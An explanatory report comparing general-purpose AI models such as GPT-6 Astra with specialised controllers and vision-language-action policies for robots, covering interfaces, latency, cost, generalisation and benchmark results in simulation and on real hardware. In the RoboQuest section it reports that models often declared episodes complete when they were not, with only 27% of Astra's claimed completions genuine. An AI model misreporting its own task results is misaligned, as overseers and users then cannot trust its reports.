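# General-purpose AI models and specialised systems as robot and vehicle controllers: cost, speed and generalisation

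## What kinds of robot controller are being compared?

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. For most of the history of robotics, engineers built a separate controller for each kind of machine and job, such as a welding arm, a warehouse cart or a self-driving car. In 2026, general-purpose models became practical enough to test seriously as an alternative. These are large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable, trained mainly on text, images and code rather than for any robot. Some can now steer a robot arm with no robot training.

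*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares a general-purpose AI model controlling a robot to a puppeteer. The model runs in a data centre, is not tuned to a particular body, and could in principle control any robot with an internet connection. Conventional robot software mostly runs on the robot itself and takes substantial engineering to fit to a new body. Isola also acknowledges that general-purpose models still respond slowly and perform far worse than dedicated systems.

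### The control loop

Every controller repeats the same cycle. Sensors measure the state of the world, the controller picks a command, and the motors carry it out.

A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and a couple of cameras is told to put a cup on a shelf. Its controller reads the camera images and the angle of each joint, then decides where the gripper should go next. After the gripper moves a few centimetres, the cameras show the cup from closer up, perhaps slightly to the left of where the first image suggested, and the next command can correct for that. This is called closed-loop control. In open-loop control, the robot follows a fixed plan without checking.

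A controller's control rate is the number of commands the machine receives each second, in hertz (Hz). Its latency is the time from a sensor reading to the command based on it.

Real robots run one control loop inside another. A fast inner loop compares each joint's actual angle with its target and adjusts the motor to reduce the difference. A slower outer loop sets the targets. A car has the same structure, with steering and braking in place of joints. The controllers below differ mostly in the outer loop.

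### One cup, four controllers

The traditional choice is a specialised pipeline, a controller engineered for one kind of machine and task, usually with separate stages for perception, planning and control. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern example. A stereo camera on the robot's wrist takes a single pair of pictures. One neural network estimates the depth of every pixel to produce a cloud of 3D points, and another proposes grips for whatever is in that cloud. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, labels the objects and rewrites the instruction to put the cup on the shelf as a formal goal, On(cup, shelf). The software builds a rough solid shape for each object. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions (move, pick, move while holding, place), trying many grips and paths in parallel and rejecting those that cause a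 collision. If a soda can blocks the cup, the planner can add a step that moves the can first. Finally, a feedback controller makes the arm follow the path, pulling each joint towards its planned angle much as a spring would.

TiPToP takes its pictures once and then runs open-loop, so if the cup slips, the arm carries on without it. Most of the failures that Shen and colleagues traced were unstable grasps of this kind. They could trace them because a person can inspect the output of each stage. By default, the system wraps each object in a convex hull, a solid with no hollows, so it would treat an open bookcase as a block. It could easily put the cup on top, but putting it between two boards would need a slower mode that reconstructs the full shape, which takes about ten seconds per object.

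Older pipelines leave even more to the engineer. The pick-and-place routine in *SceneSmith* (2026) calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to a given point (inverse kinematics), then links a fixed series of poses: before the grasp, at the grasp, before the placement, and at the placement. Much of a pipeline's reliability depends on settings such as limits on gripper speed and acceleration and extra clearance around obstacles. To create a deliberately worse version for comparison, the researchers removed these limits and the extra clearance, which made drops and collisions more likely.

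The second controller learns the movement from examples. A policy is a program, often a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, and a narrow policy is a small one trained for a single task or skill. A person repeatedly operates the arm through the task while a computer records each run, called a demonstration, so nobody writes down the geometry of the cup. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, made this affordable with ALOHA, a two-armed rig costing under $20,000, on which the operator moves one pair of arms and a second pair copies them. *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) used a modified ALOHA and recorded joint positions and images 50 times a second. The team then reduced the data to 25 samples a second because tiny variations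 in the joint readings made the trained policy's movements unstable.

In imitation learning, a small error can put the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes the next prediction worse, so errors compound. To reduce this problem, Zhao and colleagues proposed the action chunk, a short run of future movements that the model outputs at once, so that it makes fewer decisions. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced another widely used method, in which the network starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions. The robot executes the sequence, then takes new readings and generates the next one, so it responds to feedback only between chunks.

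A narrow policy can be quick, smooth and small enough to run on the robot's on-board computer, which has tight limits on power, heat and price. It can handle the cup and shelf it was trained with and little else. Walking controllers for legged robots also belong in this group, though engineers usually train those in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model trained further on robot data until it can output robot movements. It takes an instruction and the current image, outputs numbers describing a small movement, and repeats the process with a new image after the arm has moved. Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a VLA from the startup Physical Intelligence that was trained on 350 hours of demonstrations and sends 15 commands a second in chunks of 15. One VLA can follow many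 different instructions, and it keeps words and concepts from its original training, but a new task still tends to need new recordings. A researcher working with OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, told Michigan Public (2025) that a person repeats the task "like 50 times or 100 times" with joysticks before the robot can do it alone.

The last of the four is a general-purpose model connected through a harness, the software that passes camera images and robot state to the model and its commands back to the robot. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied the harness used with GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. At each decision the model receives three images, one from the head and one from each wrist, along with the measured state of both arms. It replies with a target for either gripper (a position, an orientation and how far to open) or gives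 up. Ordinary code with no trained network plans the joint movements. The harness then sends the model new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target.

For the cup, the first target might be a point ten centimetres above the rim with the gripper open, the second a lower point, and the third that lower point with the gripper closed. The next image shows whether the cup is between the fingers. Wang and colleagues found that the planner occasionally produced a wild swing, which finished before the model received another image. They now stop every motion after 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, and send the model new images.

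A slow model can still produce a high control rate. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra wrote an executor, a program that streamed gripper targets to the robot at 30 Hz and enforced safety stops. Astra then sent the executor one to three seconds of targets at a time and planned the next chunk from new images.

### What the model commands

A model's interface is the level at which it commands a robot. The lower the interface, the more of the physics the model has to handle.

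| Interface | What the model sends for the cup | What other software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | A turning force for every motor, many times a second | Almost nothing |
| Joint angles | A target angle for every joint | The fast loop at the joints |
| Gripper positions | A point in space, a tilt and a gripper opening | Inverse kinematics and path planning |
| Code | A program that locates the cup, computes a grip and calls a planner | The functions the program calls |
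| Steering a learned policy | "Pick up the cup", or a correction to a proposed movement | A trained policy |
| Ready-made skills | A choice from a list, such as "pick up the cup" | A working skill for every item on the list |

Code differs from the other entries in the table because a program can contain its own feedback loop. *Code as Policies* (2022) showed that language models could write such loops. Once running, a loop reacts at the speed of the program, even if the model that wrote it is slow.

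*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested models on most of this range, from motor torques to supervising a trained policy. The same model could do well or badly depending on the interface, and models that had to drive the joints themselves mostly failed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) later found that Astra, too, did worse when it commanded joint angles than when it commanded gripper positions. The researchers attributed this to gripper positions being closer to the terms in which the model reasons.

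A higher-level interface does not always help. When Wang and colleagues gave Astra named operations in place of plain gripper targets, its score did not improve. The interface also changes what a good result means. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, withheld ready-made picking and placing functions from Astra because these "would solve part of the task outside the model". A model that succeeds by choosing "pick up the cup" from a list has shown that it understood the instruction, but the ready-made skill controlled the movement.

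### Between general and specialised

The systems lie on a scale from general-purpose to specialised. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is in the middle because it starts as a general model and is then trained to control robots.

Zhang and colleagues count a controller as a general-purpose model rather than a VLA only if no learned policy stands between the model and the robot, and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) have not been fine-tuned for the robot or the task. These rules do not cover task-specific material kept outside the weights. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra studied a benchmark's demonstrations beforehand and wrote a package of notes, reference movements and Python helpers, which it consulted on every attempt. The package served much the same purpose as task training, though the weights never changed. Wang and colleagues kept all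 such reuse out of their final system because it draws on the tasks being scored. That seems right for ranking models, but someone choosing a controller would pay the same to collect demonstrations whether they end up in the weights or in the prompt.

Specialised systems can also have general-purpose features. TiPToP is a pipeline of off-the-shelf parts, including a vision-language model that finds objects such as a cup, and it runs on several makes of arm without robot training data. It is specialised mostly because it was designed for picking things up and putting them down.

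Most working systems combine more than one kind of controller. Roboticists often call the slow, deliberate layer System 2 and the fast layer beneath it System 1, labels borrowed from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier designs. In Hi Robot, a slower model writes short verbal subgoals for a VLA. In Helix, from the company Figure AI, a slow vision-language model passes a string of numbers to a policy that runs at 200 Hz. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) describes a system in which Astra corrects the target and prepares the contact before the VLA π0.5 takes over. For humanoids, the same team put Astra on top of pretrained whole-body controllers.

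Berman and colleagues combined two kinds of controller by letting language models accept, adjust or replace the movements proposed by a vision-language-action model (VLA). On familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the VLA alone, and some language models overrode the VLA too often. The strongest language models helped on tasks that the VLA could not do at all.

### From SayCan to Astra

In 2022 a language model could not move a robot, so Google's researchers had it choose the steps. Their system, SayCan, dealt with a specific problem: a language model asked to help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave the robot a list of 551 short skills, each with a description in words, and scored every skill twice. The language model estimated how likely the description was to be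 the right next step for the instruction. A learned value function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's present situation. SayCan multiplied the two, ran the skill with the highest product and repeated the process until the best choice was "done":

score of a skill = P(description is the right next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

Suppose the cup is out of view. "Pick up the cup" might get 0.6 from the language model but only 0.1 from the value function, a product of 0.06. "Find a cup" might get 0.3 and 0.9, which makes 0.27, so the robot goes looking first. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

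On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a valid sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, it chose a valid sequence 81% of the time and completed the task 60% of the time. The gap between planning and execution widened when the team added skills for handling drawers. All the plans for 21 requests were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

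By March 2023, Google had PaLM-E, a vision-language model that wrote English commands for a second, smaller model on the robot, according to Understanding AI. PaLM-E ran in the cloud because the robots' on-board computers were too weak for it. RT-2, announced that July, produced the movements itself, without a second model. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) represented each movement as eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Each continuous quantity had 256 possible values. Because the model processed these numbers as text, the team could train it on web data and robot demonstrations together. The demonstrations came from 13 robots over 17 months. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as the next best systems. It could move a Coke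 can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. It learned new uses for the motions in its robot data from the web, but no new motions.

It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, issued one to three commands a second. It needed four AI chips outside the robot, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The 5-billion-parameter version issued about five commands a second. Brohan and colleagues suggested speeding the system up through distillation, which means training a small, fast model to imitate a large, slow one. Later VLAs instead gained speed by generating up to 50 movements in parallel.

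General-purpose models were mostly used as planners. *From Grounding to Manipulation* (Sui, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts robot systems into types, and the language-model agents it describes pass high-level actions to a separate low-level controller. Some researchers tried to give the models more control. In one attempt, GPT-4 generated gripper paths with the help of separate object detectors. As late as July 2026, the best model tested by Berman and colleagues completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it directed the gripper itself. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and that month Zhang and colleagues ranked it above all 40 public robot policies on RoboDojo, with a success rate of 22%. GPT-5.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time with the same harness, so the harness alone cannot explain the improvement.

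### Success, generalisation, latency and cost

The success rate is the share of attempts that fully complete the task. Many benchmarks also report a score with credit for partial progress, which is higher. On RoboDojo, for example, Astra had a 22% success rate and a score of 29 out of 100. Test conditions also affect the results. In their balance and walking tests, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while models computed their next command, so those results show what a model could do if it answered instantly. Other teams allow ten times the usual number of movements, so a robot that needs several tries can still succeed.

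Generalisation is how well a controller keeps succeeding in situations that its training or preparation did not cover. Brohan and colleagues tested new objects, new backgrounds and new environments separately, and tests can also use new tasks and new robot bodies. It is harder to tell what is new to a general-purpose model, because its training text often includes standard test problems. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like task for that reason.

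A model that uses action chunks can have a high control rate and still have high latency. A chunk of 15 movements at 15 Hz covers one second. If the robot executes the whole chunk before using a new image, and someone moves the cup it is reaching for just after the last image, the arm keeps heading for the old spot for up to a second, plus the time the model takes to compute the next chunk. The motors receive 15 commands a second throughout.

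Building a controller takes engineering hours, demonstrations and training, and running it requires either an on-board computer or a payment for each call to a model in the cloud. Failed attempts also cost money, so cost per success is a fairer measure of running cost. It is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If a robot putting cups on a shelf costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs $5. This formula assumes that a failure costs no more than another try, so it understates the cost when a failure does damage, such as when the robot drops a cup on the floor and breaks it.

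## How well do general-purpose models control robots today?

In simulation, the best general-purpose models now score higher on average than the robot-trained models they are compared with. On real robots, they reliably pick up and put down rigid objects, but they mostly fail when a task depends on exact contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket. Nearly all the evidence dates from July to November 2026, and the models improved so much in that time that the July results already come from an earlier generation of models.

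### July: Claude and other models before Astra

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models from five providers. For manipulation, they used a simulated Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm on a fixed base, and 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove. Each model made 200 attempts, five at each task. It moved the gripper in small steps and after each one received camera images and force readings from the gripper, but not the coordinates of the objects.

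Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completing 11 of 200 attempts. Newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach, touch and grasp the right object. Part of the difficulty was locating objects. The team gave the models a cursor, a red X they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects made little difference.

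With legged robots, performance depended even more on the interface. No model got a simulated humanoid up from the floor in any trial. Several could keep a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2 balanced for almost two seconds by writing a short control program. When the models sent speed and turning commands to a pretrained walking policy, they could complete simple navigation tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of eleven navigation tasks. No model got a physical Go2 to walk one loop of an office's corridors. In another test on the same robot, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and made the robot charge at the door until the researchers stopped it.

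In the supervision tests, the models could override MolmoAct, a VLA. On the 40 familiar tasks, again with 200 trials per model, supervision produced far more successes than direct control, but substantially fewer than MolmoAct achieved alone. Mythos Preview reduced MolmoAct's success more than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it overrode good proposals more often.

Berman and colleagues tested what happens when the VLA's proposals are bad by building three new tasks in LIBERO scenes and giving each model 12 attempts at each. MolmoAct alone completed none of them. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did a little better, and only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 followed the VLA about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, which suggests that they were not judging its proposals. The experiment shows that supervision can help, but with 36 trials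 per model and a baseline of zero, it gives only a rough idea of how much.

### RoboDojo: one model, many scores

GPT-6 Astra topped RoboDojo in September with a 22% success rate, in the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues. That score reflects the difficulty of the benchmark as much as Astra's ability. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) lists five rival policies with success rates between 3% and 14%, although the rivals train on RoboDojo's full set of demonstrations.

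Astra's own rate depends heavily on the harness and the rules. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* introduced a harness called RoboDawn, which raised the rate to 36%, or 47% when Astra also saw one example. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, an October study by SenseTime and partners, changed the test conditions most. It gave Astra notes that the model had prepared from the benchmark's demonstrations and allowed up to ten times the usual number of movements.

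| Controller on RoboDojo | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5, a VLA trained on RoboDojo | 6.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, trained on RoboDojo | 13.9% |
| Astra, one gripper target per decision (SenseTime's baseline) | 15.6% |
| Astra, first evaluation (Zhang and colleagues) | 22% |
| Astra in RoboDawn, no example | 35.7% |
| Astra in RoboDawn, one example | 47.2% |
| Astra with notes from demonstrations, supervising π0.5 | 49.2% |
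| Astra with notes from demonstrations, up to ten times the movements | 81.9% |

These figures are not all strictly comparable. SenseTime's baseline, for example, is an average over groups of tasks. The last row's lead over the trained policies is also not a fair comparison, because their published results come from runs under the standard limit. Extra movements alone roughly tripled Astra's success rate, because it often noticed a failed grasp and tried again.

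The SenseTime team also repeated Anthropic's supervision experiment with a different pair of models and got the opposite result. The VLA, π0.5, had trained on RoboDojo but succeeded only 6.9% of the time. When Astra set subgoals and let π0.5 carry them out unchecked, success fell to 5.8%. When Astra reviewed each proposed movement before the robot made it, success rose to 23.6%, and reviewing four movements at a time gave 25.8%. Both rates exceed the sum of the rates for Astra alone (15.6%) and π0.5 alone (6.9%). The result probably differs from Anthropic's July result because of the quality of the VLA. MolmoAct was already good at LIBERO, so a supervisor was more likely to hurt its performance than improve it, whereas π0.5 failed so often on RoboDojo that supervision could do little harm. Astra is also a stronger supervisor than the models Anthropic tested, and neither experiment separates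 the two effects.

Average scores hide some tasks on which trained policies do much better than general-purpose models. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that on RoboDojo's tube insertion task, Astra never succeeded when controlling the robot directly, while the best specialised entry succeeded 74.7% of the time.

General-purpose models have an advantage on memory tasks if the harness keeps enough history. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) found that Astra completed 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%) on RoboMME, a benchmark of tasks that require the robot to remember earlier events, against 60.8% for the best learned policy. Astra succeeded in 38.7% of RoboDojo's memory episodes with a harness that kept images from only the last two turns. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their harnesses, so the gap between Astra's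 scores does not isolate the effect of memory.

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) graded 105,429 of Astra's individual actions from 2,100 RoboDojo episodes and found that 77% did what the model intended, but only 22% of the episodes succeeded. Episodes averaged about 50 actions, so at that rate a typical one includes about a dozen failed actions, and one that the model cannot undo is enough to make the episode fail.

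### RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 pick-and-place tasks for a single simulated Franka arm. The benchmark comes with no training demonstrations, so robot-trained models have to attempt it with whatever they learned elsewhere. The leaderboard that NVIDIA maintains showed these results in December 2026:

| Controller | Kind | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Agent built on a language model | 2,579 of 3,000 | 86.0% |
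| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agent built on GPT-6 Astra | 685 of 1,200 | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | Robot-trained model | 1,531 of 3,000 | 51.0% |
| Cosmic | Planning pipeline with neural networks | 508 of 1,200 | 42.3% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 336 of 1,200 | 28.0% |

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, report a similar 85.6% for an agent running Gemini 4 Argon.

AMP1 had an advantage because it received depth images and Lakeside did not. Depth is unlikely to explain the whole lead, since Cosmic also used it and scored 42.3%. Cosmic is still impressive for its size, with about 350 million parameters across its networks, compared with 5 billion for Lakeside.

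The Astra agent's lead over Lakeside comes mostly from the harder tasks. On tasks NVIDIA classes as simple, the two are almost level, with Astra succeeding 59.4% of the time and Lakeside 57.6%. On tasks that involve stacking, turning objects the right way up or using them appropriately, Astra succeeds 54.1% of the time and Lakeside 30.7%. A VLA called BiMind v0.5 beats Astra on tasks that involve counting or spatial relations between objects, with 58.6% against 55.5%. A trained model can therefore be the better choice for a particular job, despite Astra's average lead of six points.

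Astra's results on RoboLab also vary with the rules. SenseTime's agent rose from 57.1% to 69.2% with the tenfold movement limit. In September *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reported a far wider gap between Astra and robot-trained models on five RoboLab tasks, with five runs each. Astra succeeded in all 25 runs controlling the arm directly and in 22 working with a VLA, while the three robot-trained models succeeded in two, four and three. However, Astra could repeat failed attempts, and in two of its runs the team allowed 500 decisions instead of the standard 180. Five hand-picked tasks are also a weaker basis for comparison than all 120.

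The interface also affects performance. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), which ran 20 RoboLab tasks three times each, Astra did much better when it chose a point in space and ordinary software moved the arm there than when it generated the robot's low-level actions. In the Astranomy project, NVIDIA researchers studied the more direct approach, in which Astra outputs action chunks as a robot-trained policy would. *AgentRoboCritic* graded 56 episodes from that project, of which 52% succeeded.

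RoboLab compares controllers on tasks that none of them prepared for, which suits general-purpose models, but a developer with one job in mind would train a controller for it. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) did this in simulation with two tasks, taking the lid off a gift box and moving a block from the box to a tray. Before this training, π0.5 succeeded 0% of the time. After training on 1,000 successful runs, it succeeded 53% of the time, the same rate as Claude Opus 5.5 controlling the arms step by step, and it finished far sooner. Claude's average reward, which credits partial progress, was slightly higher, at 0.93 against 0.87.

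### Real robots

The first widely reported physical test of Astra came from Robocurve in September. According to *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), Astra controlled YAM robot arms by sending gripper positions and orientations, based on three camera views and the state of the arms. The set-up allowed at most 20 model calls per run and limited the arms to a quarter of full speed. Each task had 20 trials. Astra put a red block in a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

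Robocurve also compared Astra with the VLA MolmoAct2 on StationeryBench, a test of two-armed tasks. *AgentRoboCritic* graded 100 episodes from this test and found that 7% succeeded, although 58% of the individual actions had the intended effect.

SenseTime and its partners ran the broadest physical study, with eight robot set-ups ranging from single arms to a humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations or notes from earlier runs. It received a written description of the robot (joint limits, camera positions, safety rules and sometimes advice about where to grip) and normally had 60 minutes per trial. A person judged the outcome, and an operator with an emergency stop stood by throughout.

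| Real-robot task | Robot | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing rigid objects | Several | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth | Franka 3 arm | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug | Three different set-ups | 0 of 11 |
| Navigating and searching | Wheeled robot with an arm | 9 of 23 |
| Picking up and dropping an object | Unitree G1 humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Turning, approaching and stopping | Unitree G1 humanoid | 3 of 3 |

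The samples are small, and even zero successes in 11 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. But the plug result is consistent with the puzzle-piece result and with a pilot in *VICTR*, where Astra put a square onto a peg in 20% of attempts, with or without demonstrations, and never finished a sorting task. In one peg attempt, the square knocked the peg out of position, and Astra noticed and reached further to continue. *VICTR* concludes that Astra planned well but that robot-specific policies still had the advantage in physical execution.

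### Tests that rank only general-purpose models

The remaining results show how fast general-purpose models are improving and which of them is ahead. No specialised system was tested on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether a purpose-built controller would have done better.

Ember-0, a benchmark from the robotics infrastructure company XDOF, is the clearest measure of progress on real hardware. It has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, including picking up bread with tongs, tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, and finding a hidden marker pen. Each model attempts every task 30 times, and people label the substeps, failed grasps and collisions. In September, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Two months later, ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reported 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With 480 trials per model, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

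The gain was very uneven. With the tongs, successes rose from 3 in 30 attempts to 27 in 30. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt in the test. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Cloth and rope change shape whenever the gripper pulls on them, so a plan made from one image quickly goes out of date, and the robots had no touch sensors to make up for that. Each decision still took about ten seconds.

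Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim on November 25. It followed AA-Robotics, an October preview in which models controlled physical robot arms in the company's lab. In the simulated version, each model controls a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The model works as a coding agent, so it can write programs as well as issue commands. It gets five practice episodes per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

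GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 (with credit for partial progress) and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. Results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

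*RoboQuest* (2026) tests whether robots can search, inspect and try things out before acting. It ran 500 episodes per model, and no model solved any episode of Blackout Search, one of its two open-ended search tasks. Excluding the Puzzle Box task, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra succeeded roughly two to three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models often submitted episodes as complete when they were not. Only 27% of the episodes that Astra submitted as complete were actually complete.

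### Why simulator and real-robot scores diverge

Under the SenseTime study's generous rules, Astra achieved success rates above 95% on simulated benchmarks such as the LIBERO family, but failed every attempt to insert a real plug. Inaccurate simulation does not explain the whole difference, because the simulated and physical tasks were different. Both included moving rigid objects, and on those tasks the physical success rate was just as high. NVIDIA also finds that RoboLab ranks policies in much the same order as RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. The two benchmarks can rank controllers similarly even when success rates on them differ.

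Pausing the simulator is the most obvious difference, but it explains less than one might expect for a fixed arm. RoboDojo's standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, and Astra computed for an average of 55 minutes per episode while the simulator was paused. But a plug stays still while a model computes, so Berman and colleagues let the simulator run during their arm tests.

The pause matters a great deal when something else in the scene is changing. SenseTime's researchers asked Astra to make breakfast in a simulated apartment where time continued while the model was thinking. Using the robot's camera, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner when the egg had set, but carrying out that decision took too long and the egg charred. In another episode, the refrigerator stood open for almost eight minutes while the robot carried fruit to a table. A check of the final state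 would have missed this because the door was closed by the end.

Repeated attempts probably account for more of the gap. In 64 episodes of LIBERO-MAX, a version of LIBERO with changes to the scene, the agents graded by *AgentRoboCritic* succeeded 98% of the time even though only half of their actions had the intended effect. That is possible only when a failed action has minor consequences. On a physical robot, a gripper that presses too hard on a table can trigger a protective stop, which usually ends the trial. Two of three plug attempts on one arm ended in a joint collision fault. Overheating in a mobile robot's torso stopped both of its attempts to collect flowers, and a hand's finger joints stalled and reached 62 °C after repeated grasps. Ten times as many movements would not have helped in any of these cases.

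Simulated tests also tend to give the controller information that is hard to get on a real robot. In the RoboLab protocol that *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) followed, the agent received the robot's exact geometry, depth images without noise and perfectly calibrated cameras. Real depth cameras produce noisy images, and a camera a few millimetres out of place can make an insertion fail. The protocol also started every episode of a task from the same scene, so ten attempts were little test of how the agent would handle a different arrangement.

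Studying demonstrations also helped Astra, raising its success on four simulated humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. It had no demonstrations in the physical study. Human help could partly replace them. On one pair of robotic hands, Astra failed all three grasping attempts, then succeeded in three further attempts after a person wrote grasping scripts for it. That kind of help is part of the work of setting up the robot, and a success rate reported without mentioning it would be misleading.

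The effect of familiarity with published benchmarks is harder to assess. LIBERO is well known, and a general-purpose model may have encountered descriptions of its tasks, or even its code, during training. But the models that Anthropic tested in July had the same opportunity and finished no more than 5.5% of the tasks, so familiarity alone does not produce a high score. RoboDojo's open group gives a more direct sign of dependence on known tasks. That group has no demonstrations of its own, so Astra had to use notes taken from the other groups, and its success was lowest there.

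Some errors in automatic scoring instead make general-purpose models look worse. One simulated task asks the robot to put three condiments in a box, but the success check also requires two of the bottles to stand upright, which the instruction doesn't mention. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of another system's failures, which found that about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted. A policy trained on demonstrations can learn such unstated rules by imitation, but a model working from the instruction has to guess them.

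The remaining difference is physical contact. When a plug meets the edge of a socket, the arm has to sense which way the plug is misaligned and yield slightly, many times a second. A general-purpose model that sends a gripper position every few seconds receives a picture only after the movement has ended, when the plug may already have jammed or slipped. Simulators can reproduce this difficulty, as Astra's score of zero on RoboDojo's tube insertion task shows, but most benchmark averages include few such tasks.

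Contact is also difficult partly because the robot's cameras cannot always see where objects will meet. In one physical test, a single arm failed to put a flower in a vase. The stem pointed straight down from the gripper, and the wrist camera could not see the mouth of the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until that arm's wrist camera had a clear view of the opening, then inserted the flower. An operator recording demonstrations would rarely make this movement, because they can already see the vase from beside the robot.

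## Which kind copes better with new objects, places and robots?

A general-purpose model usually needs the least preparation when something changes. Often someone only has to rewrite the prompt, whereas a VLA may need new demonstrations and a specialised pipeline may need new code. This helps most when the new situation mainly requires recognising things and deciding what to do. It helps much less when the job depends on force and exact contact, and matters little in a workplace where hardly anything changes.

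### Five kinds of change

Suppose a robot reliably puts a certain cup on a certain shelf. It might face a new object (a mug with a large handle), a new scene (another kitchen, or the same one at dusk), new wording ("clear the table"), a new task (filling the cup) or a new body (a different arm). A controller can cope with one of these changes and fail at another, so saying that it generalises means little without specifying the kind of change.

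| What changes | Specialised pipeline | VLA | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Nothing if the gripping software can handle the shape, otherwise new code | Nothing if training covered similar objects, otherwise new demonstrations | Usually nothing |
| Scene | New calibration, and sometimes a new map or new clearances | Demonstrations in the new place, or earlier training in many places | Usually nothing beyond new camera images |
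| Wording | A language model in front of the planner, or new rules | Nothing if training covered similar instructions | Nothing |
| Task | New code for the steps and the grips | Often tens to hundreds of new demonstrations | A new prompt, sometimes with notes or examples |
| Robot body | A new geometric model, calibration and tuning | Usually demonstrations on the new robot | A written description of the robot and a connection to its existing controllers |

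These needs are typical, but every column has exceptions. TiPToP, for example, is a pipeline, but it can pick up new objects because its networks generate possible grips for any cloud of 3D points. The last column covers only what is needed to get the model started, and making it succeed takes much more.

GPT-6 Astra seems to handle changes of appearance well. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (October 2026), it completed a simulated task with a stove and a moka pot under seven different changes: background, camera angle, wording, lighting, layout, the robot's starting position and sensor noise. It also grasped a roller in five randomly generated scenes. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often Astra copes with such changes. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (October 2026) reported that Astra did about as well with vague instructions as with standard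 ones.

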